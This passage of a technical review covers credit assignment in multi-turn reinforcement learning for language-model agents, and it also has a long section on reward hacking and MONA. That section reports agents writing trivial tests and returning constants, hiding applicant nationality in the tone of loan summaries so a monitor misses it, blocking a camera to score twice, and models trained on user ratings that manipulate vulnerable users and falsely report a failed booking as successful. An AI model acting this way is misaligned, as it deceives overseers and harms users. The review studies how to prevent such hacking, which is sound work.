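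Real critics make mistakes, and $\lambda$ determines how much those mistakes affect the credit each turn gets. If the critic has learned nothing about the first turn and predicts 0.6 after both a lookup and a guess, then with $\lambda = 0$ a lookup gets no credit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, lookups outscore guesses by 0.54 on average instead of the true 0.60. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference is exactly 0.60 whatever the critic predicts, because the critic is then only a baseline. Scores depend more on the critic in longer tasks. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the actual outcome has a weight of only 0.12 in the score of a turn twenty turns before the end.

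A token-level critic cannot safely use $\lambda = 0.9$, because even with 0.99 the outcome's weight a thousand tokens earlier would be about 0.00004. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept both $\lambda$ and the discount factor at 1 for token-level PPO. For Turn-PPO, they found that $\lambda = 0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.99 worked well. A discount of 0.99 per turn changes the objective slightly, since success on turn 10 is worth about 9% less than success on turn 1.

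They compared the methods on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on Sokoban. The figures are average rewards:

| Benchmark | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
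| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Three of the five GRPO runs collapsed. On WebShop, Li, Zhou and colleagues tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty and using more varied tasks in each batch. Only the more varied tasks helped, and they delayed the collapse without preventing it. Other groups have trained GRPO on both benchmarks without a collapse, so Li, Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that giving every turn the same advantage is a fundamental flaw. Their PPO runs on WebShop also had 16 times as many different tasks in each batch as their GRPO runs.

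Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO in all five rows, but the margin was clear only on Sokoban. It also computes and clips importance ratios per turn instead of per token, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the critic. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that both versions of PPO take the same amount of compute to run. Unlike GRPO, both need a second model in memory and a carefully tuned learning rate for the critic.

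### A critic that knows the answer

A critic can use information that the agent doesn't have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark ColBench, in which an agent writes a Python function for a simulated user. The agent starts with a vague description and has up to ten rounds to ask questions. It succeeds if the function passes ten hidden tests. Only the critic and the simulated user see the reference code.

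A baseline can depend on the reference code because the code exists before the conversation starts and the agent's actions cannot change it. In a single task, the critic may reward a lucky guess about what the user wants, but across tasks the unlucky guesses balance this out.

Training has two stages and uses 15,000 stored conversations:

1. The critic compares two attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and learns to give the better attempt a higher total over its turns.
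2. The agent writes 16 candidate replies at each turn and the critic ranks them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses, then trains the agent to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

Both stages are approximations. Comparing two attempts constrains only the total advantage of each, so a critic that gives two turns in an attempt $+0.3$ and $+0.1$ fits the comparison as well as one that swaps the two numbers. Many overlapping attempts are needed to determine how the total divides between turns. The DPO stage uses the ranking of the advantages but not their size, so, like copying an expert, it gives a lookup no more weight than a careful answer.

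The method still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming tasks from 22.4% to 40.4%. DPO on whole conversations, without a critic, reached 34.4%. When the critic could not see the reference code, success fell to 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method reached 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for DPO on whole conversations.

### Comparing actions from the same state

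Agents often return to a web page or a room they have already visited. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* to compare single actions without a critic or any extra trajectories. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a group of trajectories from the same task and starting state, as in GRPO.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once in the group.
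3. For each of these states, take the discounted return-to-go of every action the agent tried there and subtract their average.
4. Add the result to the ordinary GRPO score.

In the two-turn example, the average after a lookup estimates 0.9 and the average after a guess estimates 0.3, which are the values a critic would have to learn. If both parts of the score have equal weight and neither is divided by the standard deviation, the score after a lookup is roughly $(R - 0.6) + (R - 0.9) = 2(R - 0.75)$. GiGPO therefore removes half of the upstream effect that makes GRPO noisy. States that occur only once keep their ordinary score, so their gradients are half as large. This changes how much weight different states get, but not the direction of the gradient at each state.

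The discount also favours shorter solutions. Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same search results and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, opening the right item has a return of 0.95, opening the wrong item 0.86 and clicking "next page" 0. The average is 0.60, so opening the wrong item still gets a score of $+0.26$. The three actions are ranked correctly, but without the discount, opening either item would have the same return.

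### When exact repeats are rare

GiGPO depends on repeated states, which are rare in free text. Suppose a user's reply to the agent can take 100 equally likely wordings. In a group of eight trajectories, the chance that at least two share the same first reply is 25%, and the chance that at least two share both the first and second replies is about 0.3%. When no states match, GiGPO's additional score is zero and the method reduces to GRPO.

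A developer can match states more loosely. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of GiGPO that groups states with equivalent meanings. Imperfect matches are fairly safe. If the software treated a lookup and a guess as the same state, the average would be 0.6, which is GRPO's baseline. But the matching rule must use only what happened before the action, because grouping turns by the reply that followed would make the baseline depend on the action.

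*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphGPO, which relies much more heavily on correct matches. GraphGPO merges all of a group's trajectories into one graph, in which each distinct state is a node and each action an arrow. It then finds the shortest path from every state to success, which may combine parts of several attempts. An action's reward is $\omega^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of steps from the resulting state to success and $\omega$ is below 1. The method compares this reward with those of other actions from the same state and adds the ordinary GRPO score.

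Assigning credit to single turns can reward good steps in failed attempts. Early in training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65% of the steps in successful attempts made none.

GraphGPO assumes a deterministic environment, where a path that worked once will work again. It measures how short the path to success could be, which differs from the probability of success when outcomes depend on chance. In the two-turn example, once one lookup and one guess in the group have led to success, GraphGPO counts both resulting states as one step from success. A lookup and a guess then earn the same reward, $\omega^2$, although lookups succeed three times as often, and only the ordinary GRPO score still favours lookups. In a group with four guesses, at least one succeeds 76% of the time.

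GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO ran in the same setup, with groups of eight and three random seeds for most results. The scores are success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

State matching helped a lot on ALFWorld, but the graph added little. The graph helped more on Sokoban, which is fully deterministic. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 67.1% with GRPO, 76.9% with GiGPO and 87.0% with GraphGPO. Building the graph and computing the scores took about 0.13 seconds per training step, compared with 217 seconds for sampling trajectories.

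Cheng and colleagues also tried resampling every group in which all attempts had the same outcome. This raised GiGPO's score with the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 90.9% to 96.4% on ALFWorld and from 73.8% to 81.3% on WebShop. These gains are larger than those from switching to GraphGPO, although resampling requires more trajectories.

### Branching

If states don't repeat by themselves, the software can return to a turn and sample several continuations from it. Their average outcome estimates the state's value without a critic. This branching preserves the original objective as long as the current policy generates the continuations.

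MT-GRPO branches at every turn except the last, so with $G$ samples per turn it needs $G^{K-1}$ trajectories for a $K$-turn task. For two turns, that is no more than GRPO needs, but for four turns and eight samples per turn, it is 512 trajectories. The method also requires every trajectory in a group to have the same number of turns. Following one trajectory and running eight continuations from each of its turns requires less sampling. For a twenty-turn task, this takes 1,680 turns, about ten times as many as an ordinary group of eight trajectories.

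The more a decision affects success, the fewer continuations are needed to evaluate it. In the two-turn example, four continuations after a lookup and four after a guess are enough to make the difference in success at least twice its standard error. Distinguishing a careful answer from a hasty one after a lookup takes 70 continuations of each. It therefore makes sense to branch at a few important turns, if the developer can identify them.

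Branching also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A developer can copy a software container, but not a live website or a person. SWEET-RL avoids this requirement by using its critic to score the 16 candidate replies, so the user never has to answer them. Methods that train the last turn first also use branching.

### Signals from the model, a judge or the user

Four methods from the second half of 2026 assign credit to single turns using information from the conversation. They need no trained critic or extra trajectories, but all of them change the objective.

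*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) computes how much more likely the model's own action becomes when a short text about useful skills is added to the context. The method treats the increase as evidence that the attempt will succeed. It uses the group's success rate as its initial estimate of the chance of success and updates that estimate after each turn. It then multiplies the GRPO score by a larger factor for turns that move the estimate toward the actual outcome, and by a smaller factor for other turns. The factor is always positive, so it never changes the score's sign.

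It can still create a preference between equally good actions. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, the baseline is 0.5, and the skill text favours only one of them. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the favoured action scores $+0.75$ when it succeeds and $-0.25$ when it fails, or $+0.25$ on average. The other action averages $-0.25$. Training then pushes the agent toward the skill text's advice, which helps only if the advice is good. On ALFWorld, the method raised success from GRPO's 81.2% to 89.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. StepOPSD, an earlier method that also uses the skill text, scored 88.4%.

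*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the summaries that an agent writes when its context gets too long. In each summary, the agent cites the turns that provided important evidence. In successful attempts, cited turns get a larger multiple of the score, unless similar turns are cited in failed attempts. Turns cited only in failed attempts can get a larger penalty. Two searches count as similar if they return many of the same documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions.

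*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen judge model to label each turn for progress, use of known information and compliance with the task. In one example, an agent must remove a song from every playlist, but deletes it from one and overlooks another it has already seen. The agent gets $+0.5$ for progress and $-0.6$ for misusing information, a total of $-0.1$. A clear violation of the task caps the score at $-0.9$. The method then centres these scores across the group and adds them to GRPO's scores, so the agent can still learn when all attempts have the same outcome. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.1 on three agent benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for GRPO. Turn rewards can also do harm. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best competing method that used them scored about two points below GRPO.

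In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wen and colleagues introduce feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), which scores each turn by the user's next message. A turn gets $+1$ if the user confirms something or supplies requested information, and $-1$ if the user asks for clarification, objects or changes their mind. Because dialogue states rarely repeat, FACA compares reactions at the same position in different conversations. Zhao and colleagues state that this is not potential-based shaping, and limit its weight to half that of the final outcome. An agent could still earn extra credit by asking for details it doesn't need.

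Three models were trained per method at each of two sizes. Averaged over nine customer-service domains, the success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Almost all of the larger model's gain comes from two telecom domains, where success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Over the other seven domains, the average gain was only 0.4 points for the larger model, compared with 2.7 points for the smaller one.

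### Which results are comparable

The table lists a main result for each method with published scores. Results are percentages or points out of 100, except Turn-PPO's, which are average rewards.

| Method | Benchmark | Model size | Baseline | Baseline score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GRPO | TriviaQA, two turns | 7B | GRPO, summed rewards | 33.5 | 50.1 |
| MT-PPO | Seven question sets | 7B | PPO, final reward only | 43.2 | 44.7 |
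| MT-PPO | Sokoban | 3B | PPO, summed rewards | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | Five maths sets | 7B | GRPO | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| Turn-PPO | WebShop | 3B | Token-level PPO | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Turn-PPO | Sokoban | 7B | Token-level PPO | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| SWEET-RL | ColBench programming | 8B | DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 | 40.4 |
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| GraphGPO | ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 83.3 | 95.3 |
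| AgentOPSD | ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 81.2 | 89.1 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8B | Best competing method | – | 8.5 higher |
| ProCAP | Three agent benchmarks | 9B | GRPO | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| FACA | Nine service domains | 14B | GRPO | 42.5 | 52.7 |

Only the GiGPO and GraphGPO rows share a setup. AgentOPSD used the same benchmark and a model of the same size, but its GRPO baseline was two points lower. The Sokoban rows use different models and success measures.

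Baseline results vary widely between papers. Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 9% on WebShop, but the gap in Cheng and colleagues' runs was 2.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.4 with a 7-billion-parameter one. PPO matched GRPO on WebShop in the *Turn-PPO* experiments, but in Cheng and colleagues' results it trailed GRPO by 20 points with the smaller model and 6 with the larger. A gain of a few points over a paper's own GRPO run is therefore weak evidence that one way of assigning credit is better than another.

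## Withholding credit between turns on purpose

Better credit assignment helps an agent maximize its reward, whether or not that reward measures what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developer would object to. Some hacks take a single turn, such as flattering a user who is about to rate the reply. In others, an early turn sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary training reinforces the early turn because it credits that turn with the later reward.

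Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a Google DeepMind method that stops later rewards from being credited to earlier turns. It deliberately drops the term that fresh-prompt training drops by mistake, and replaces it with an overseer's judgement.

### The term that MONA removes

At turn $t$, ordinary training favours actions with a high expected return-to-go. MONA favours actions with a high immediate reward plus approval:

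$$\begin{aligned} \text{Ordinary:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_t + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j>t} r_j}_{\text{removed by MONA}} \,\Big] \\ \text{MONA:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_t + \underbrace{r^A(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{approval}} \,\Big] \end{aligned}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that immediately follows the action, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule. It has no time limit, but it must not use what happened later in the trajectory. The training code splits each trajectory into one-turn episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

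In the two-turn example, an overseer who scores a lookup 0.9 and a guess 0.3 restores the full first-turn gradient. With scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the agent still learns to prefer lookups, but more slowly. If the overseer scores them equally, the lookup probability stays at one half and success rises no higher than 0.65.

Iterative PPO has almost the same form, but it estimates future returns from those observed in past conversations. If preparing a hack led to higher returns in those conversations, the estimate will favour preparing it again.

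### Writing tests and judging loans

Two of the three test environments are two-turn tasks for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods used the same reward at each turn, and the first turn's reward served as the approval. They differed only in whether the second turn's reward also counted toward the first turn.

In the programming task, the agent writes ten tests for a problem, then writes code that earns up to 1 point depending on how many of those tests it passes. A frozen model awards the tests up to about 0.1 points for validity and correctness, regardless of how well they cover the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the agent's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first turn with 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so the agent has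 no reason to make its tests trivial.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. Correct code would have passed too, but the reward subtracts 0.002 points per character, so leaving out the sorting function gained the agent 0.016 points. Later in training, its code returned a constant. The MONA agent used the sorting function and kept improving. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests but lower on a separate set of good tests.

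In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one $-1$. In the artificial data, cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

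The MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although a monitor that penalized any hint of nationality rarely flagged its summaries. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

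The monitor probably didn't cause this behavior, even though it looks like an agent learning to evade a monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still signalled nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

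They also tested whether the hack needed both turns by having a frozen model make the decisions from the ordinary agent's summaries. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries could sway a model other than the agent. Later the agent did much better than the frozen model, which suggests that it had learned a code shared between its two turns.

These results show that cutting the flow of reward can remove a hack, but not how often such hacks arise, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to produce them. For the programming task, they told the model that it was a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

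### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a four-by-four grid on which the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's published data, along with a small experiment of his own. The figures are percentages:

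| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0 | 11.9 |

Heath did not rerun the training behind the top two rows, so those rows confirm what the original data contain but are not an independent replication. The perfect approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended, and no real overseer has foresight that good. MONA also trained the hack out of an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so its success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

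For the bottom row, Heath trained two small classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The result is weak evidence about safety because the run lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to hack. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize a hack.

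A developer can also compromise by letting rewards flow back a limited number of steps. In the grid, a longer horizon made hacking more common, but an agent with a poor overseer needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When the agent needed more boxes, and so more steps, to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without learning the hack. But a developer won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

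### Approval must not come from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues automated the approval in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and using the copy's score. The agent learned the hack again, writing summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to decide by nationality. The copy's score estimates the return-to-go, so using it as the approval restores the term that MONA removed. Branching and critics trained on final rewards would also restore that term, although they are useful for reducing noise.

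Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. A prediction market might forecast better than either, but it is riskier because traders could notice the coded nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without telling anyone that the agent was cheating.

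### Objections and replies

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return-to-go that an expert would achieve after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do much better, so its performance is not necessarily limited to what the overseer can foresee. Suppose the expert in the two-turn example always guesses and answers hastily, and so succeeds 25% of the time. If the expert correctly estimates that a lookup would raise this to 85%, the agent learns to look facts up. It then learns from the actual reward at the second turn to answer carefully, and succeeds 95% of the time.

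But the expert has to see that lookups help. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to find a move like move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, because its value surprised humans. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The objection therefore holds for plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

The agent can also game the approval, because MONA removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards but not the incentive to make the current action look good. Learned scorers can be exploited this way. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models trained on maths have added many correct but unnecessary steps, or written very few, to raise their scores without getting more answers right.

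In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah reply that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and do less damage, and that the developer can choose how large a step to allow. In early versions of the programming task, their agent sometimes listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem, and a penalty on long code removed the incentive to do this. A reader asked whether an agent operating a computer would just learn to please its judge. The MONA team answered that an overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but would see the mistake in the history and approve going back. They also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. Their answer is plausible for booking a restaurant, but much less so for actions that an overseer can't understand even afterwards.

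The remaining objection is that MONA may lose useful long plans, and the team largely agrees. By design, MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In early 2025 the team advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. They have not measured this loss on realistic tasks, because multi-step training of language models was hard to get working when they started.

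The closest available evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by about a third when they scored each turn only by its own reward. The comparison is rough, partly because those rewards were not designed to reflect an overseer's foresight. Still, a loss that large would deter most developers unless they had strong reasons to distrust the final reward.

Even good approval does not guarantee that training will prevent unwanted multi-turn behavior. Each step toward a hack might happen to look best, or the model might start training with its own goals and plan toward them even though the reward never reinforces that planning.

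### Hacking in other agents

Evidence from other agents shows that reinforcement learning can produce hacking, but is less informative about the role of credit between turns. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks with tools. R1-Zero, which had much more intensive reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. But that training used single responses, so credit between turns cannot explain the difference.

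*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a reward hack that appeared in multi-turn training. An agent learning to navigate screens began declaring its task complete too early, and its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The remedy was to simplify the set of actions. Withholding credit between turns, as MONA does, would not have removed the incentive, because the agent needed only one wrong action to collect the reward.

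*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may be worse in long tasks, where an agent can spread an exploit over several actions, but leaves this to future work.

### Learning to manipulate users

When users provide the reward, an agent can earn more of it by changing the user than by helping. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved almost entirely properly at first. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

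In the therapy conversations, the model learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users, and it behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

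Most of this does not depend on credit between turns. The therapy and political conversations had only one turn, and the lie about the booking earned a good rating immediately. Withholding later rewards would leave those incentives in place, and using the user's rating as the overseer's approval would build them into the method.

The exception is a two-turn task in which a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it and enjoys it, the model's later replies get better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. MONA would remove the later ratings from the first turn's credit, but Williams and colleagues call this task unrealistic.

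FACA scores each turn by the user's next message, so it could have the same weakness as the booking task. A user who believes a false claim of success may well confirm it. FACA gives the final outcome more weight, but that helps only if the outcome shows that the claim was false.

Later work shows that multi-turn training can also reduce deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after a dialogue, such as one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. Across eight models given harmless-seeming instructions, about 26% of dialogue turns were deceptive. Multi-turn training that penalized false beliefs cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

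The penalty relied on a model that had access to the true facts and judged what the listener believed. An overseer of a real conversation often doesn't know the facts. When the overseer does know them, assigning credit across turns can teach honesty, because a misleading impression may build up over several messages that each look harmless.

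## Learning from data produced by an older policy

REINFORCE needs data from the current policy, but in practice much of the data comes from an earlier one. PPO and GRPO often reuse a batch for several gradient steps. Large systems also train *asynchronously*, with some machines generating trajectories while others update the weights, so that training doesn't stop for the slowest trajectory. An agent that spends an hour on a coding task may therefore finish a trajectory that it began many updates earlier. If the trainer uses trajectories in the order they finish, the early batches contain too few long ones.

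*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this staleness with two settings. The machines that generate data receive new weights every $m$ updates, and each batch then waits in a queue for $n$ updates. In one experiment, $m=16$ and $n=8$, so the data is between 8 and 23 updates old.

PPO and GRPO compensate for the older policy with an importance ratio on each token. The ratio corrects the probability of the token, but not the probability of reaching the situation in which the model wrote it.

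### What the surrogate leaves out

Write $\mu$ for the policy that generated the data and $\pi$ for the updated policy. The performance difference lemma, which also underlies Iterative PPO, gives the exact change in expected reward:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim d_t^{\pi}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\big[ A^{\mu}(h_t,a_t) \big].$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of histories that $\pi$ reaches at turn $t$, and $A^{\mu}$ is the advantage under the old policy. The old data contains histories from $\mu$ instead, so the surrogate objective averages over those:

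$$L_{\mu}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim d_t^{\mu}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \mu}\big[ \rho_t\, A^{\mu}(h_t,a_t) \big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ turns an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's. The reweighted average is PPO's objective with exact advantages and no clipping.

In the two-turn example, suppose training raises the lookup probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and, after a lookup, the probability of a careful answer from 0.5 to 0.7. The first turn contributes $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ to both formulas. After a lookup, the change at the second turn adds $0.7 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. Weighting this by the new policy's 70% lookup rate gives the true contribution of 0.014, so success rises from 0.600 to 0.734. The surrogate uses the old policy's 50% rate, which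 gives a contribution of only 0.010 and a predicted success of 0.730.

The error of 0.004 is the change in how often the agent reaches the state (0.2) multiplied by the improvement there (0.02). Both factors are zero when the policies are equal and shrink as the update gets smaller, so halving both probability changes cuts the error to a quarter, 0.001. The error is therefore second-order in the size of the update, which is why the first gradient step on a batch is exact.

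Here the surrogate is too pessimistic, which does little harm. If the probability of a careful answer after a lookup had instead fallen to 0.3, the surrogate would give 0.710, while true success would be 0.706. The surrogate would be too high because the new policy reaches the state after a lookup more often than the old policy did.

The gap between the surrogate and the true success rate can become large in long tasks. Suppose a task succeeds only if the agent gets every turn right, and training raises the chance of getting each turn right from 0.90 to 0.95. Over two turns, the true success rate rises from 0.810 to 0.903, and the surrogate gives 0.900. Over twenty turns, the true rate rises from 0.12 to 0.36, but the surrogate gives only 0.26 because it adds the twenty improvements instead of compounding them.

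Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the same error in terms of what follows each token. With a single reward $R$ at the end, it is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) - L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\Big( \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \rho_j - 1 \Big) \Big].$$

This also gives 0.004 for the two-turn example. The formula shows that a change to an early token interacts with every later change.

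### Bounds that grow with length

A *trust region* limits how far the new policy may move from the old one, so that the surrogate stays reliable. Theorists set the limit by bounding the surrogate's error. The classical bound measures the policy change by *total variation*, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. In the two-turn example, each change has a total variation of 0.2.

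Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation at any token, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average advantage at any state is then at most $2\epsilon$, and by token $t$ the distribution of states has shifted by at most $(t-1)\epsilon$. Twice the product of these, added up over the response, gives

$$|\text{error}| \le 2\,\epsilon^2\,(T^2 - T).$$

For the two-turn example, the bound is 0.16, forty times the real error. The bound gets looser with length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, take a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most $\delta = 10^{-4}$ per token, which is roughly the effect of moving a probability from 0.500 to 0.507. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677, which they call vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1. The theory therefore can't explain why PPO works on long tasks,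 though this doesn't show that PPO fails on them.

Their tighter bounds use the fact that KL divergence adds up over tokens while total variation grows only like its square root. This replaces the square of the length with $T^{3/2}$:

$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{4}{3}\, T^{3/2}\, \delta \approx 35.$$

Another bound uses $D$, the KL divergence of the whole response:

$$|\text{error}| \le 2T \sqrt{\delta D} \approx 8.2 \quad \text{for } D = 0.01.$$

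A version based on total variation gives 4.1. These are large improvements, but 4.1 still exceeds the maximum reward. Li, Liu and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous, but if the other quantities stayed the same, that would be true of the 4.1 bound only below about 1,000 tokens.

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore propose Trust Region Masking (TRM), which removes a whole response from the update if any token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold. Removing only that token would not help the guarantee, because the two policies would still differ there. A second version tests the average divergence over the response.

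The guarantee requires the threshold to hold in every context the policy could reach. If it does, the mask removes nothing, as the paper acknowledges, so the mask mainly checks whether the condition holds and protects against a few destructive updates. The paper also proves a bound without this condition, but that bound subtracts the share of rejected responses from the promised improvement. The paper recommends accepting at least 70% of responses, and at 70% the penalty is already 0.3.

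The rule also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, the rule keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 14% of 20,000-token ones. For an agent, the rule would discard all twenty turns if one token in the third turn broke the limit. This filter also depends on what the model sampled, so it can change the objective in the same way as dropping void turns. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting for length.

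The tests of TRM used an 8-billion-parameter model on single answers to competition maths problems. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither worked alone, but the two worked together. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the $10^{-4}$ in the paper's worked example, so the bounds give no useful guarantee for these runs.

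### Measuring the change in probability

PPO limits the sampled token's probability ratio, which can be a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO stops the update, although the policy has barely changed. In their other example, a likely token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, which is within the usual clipping range, even though 19% of the probability mass has moved to other tokens.

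Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) limits the change in probability instead. In its simplest form, it compares the sampled token's probability under the two policies. If the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold and the update would push them further apart, the token contributes no gradient. Like PPO, DPPO always keeps updates that bring the policies closer.

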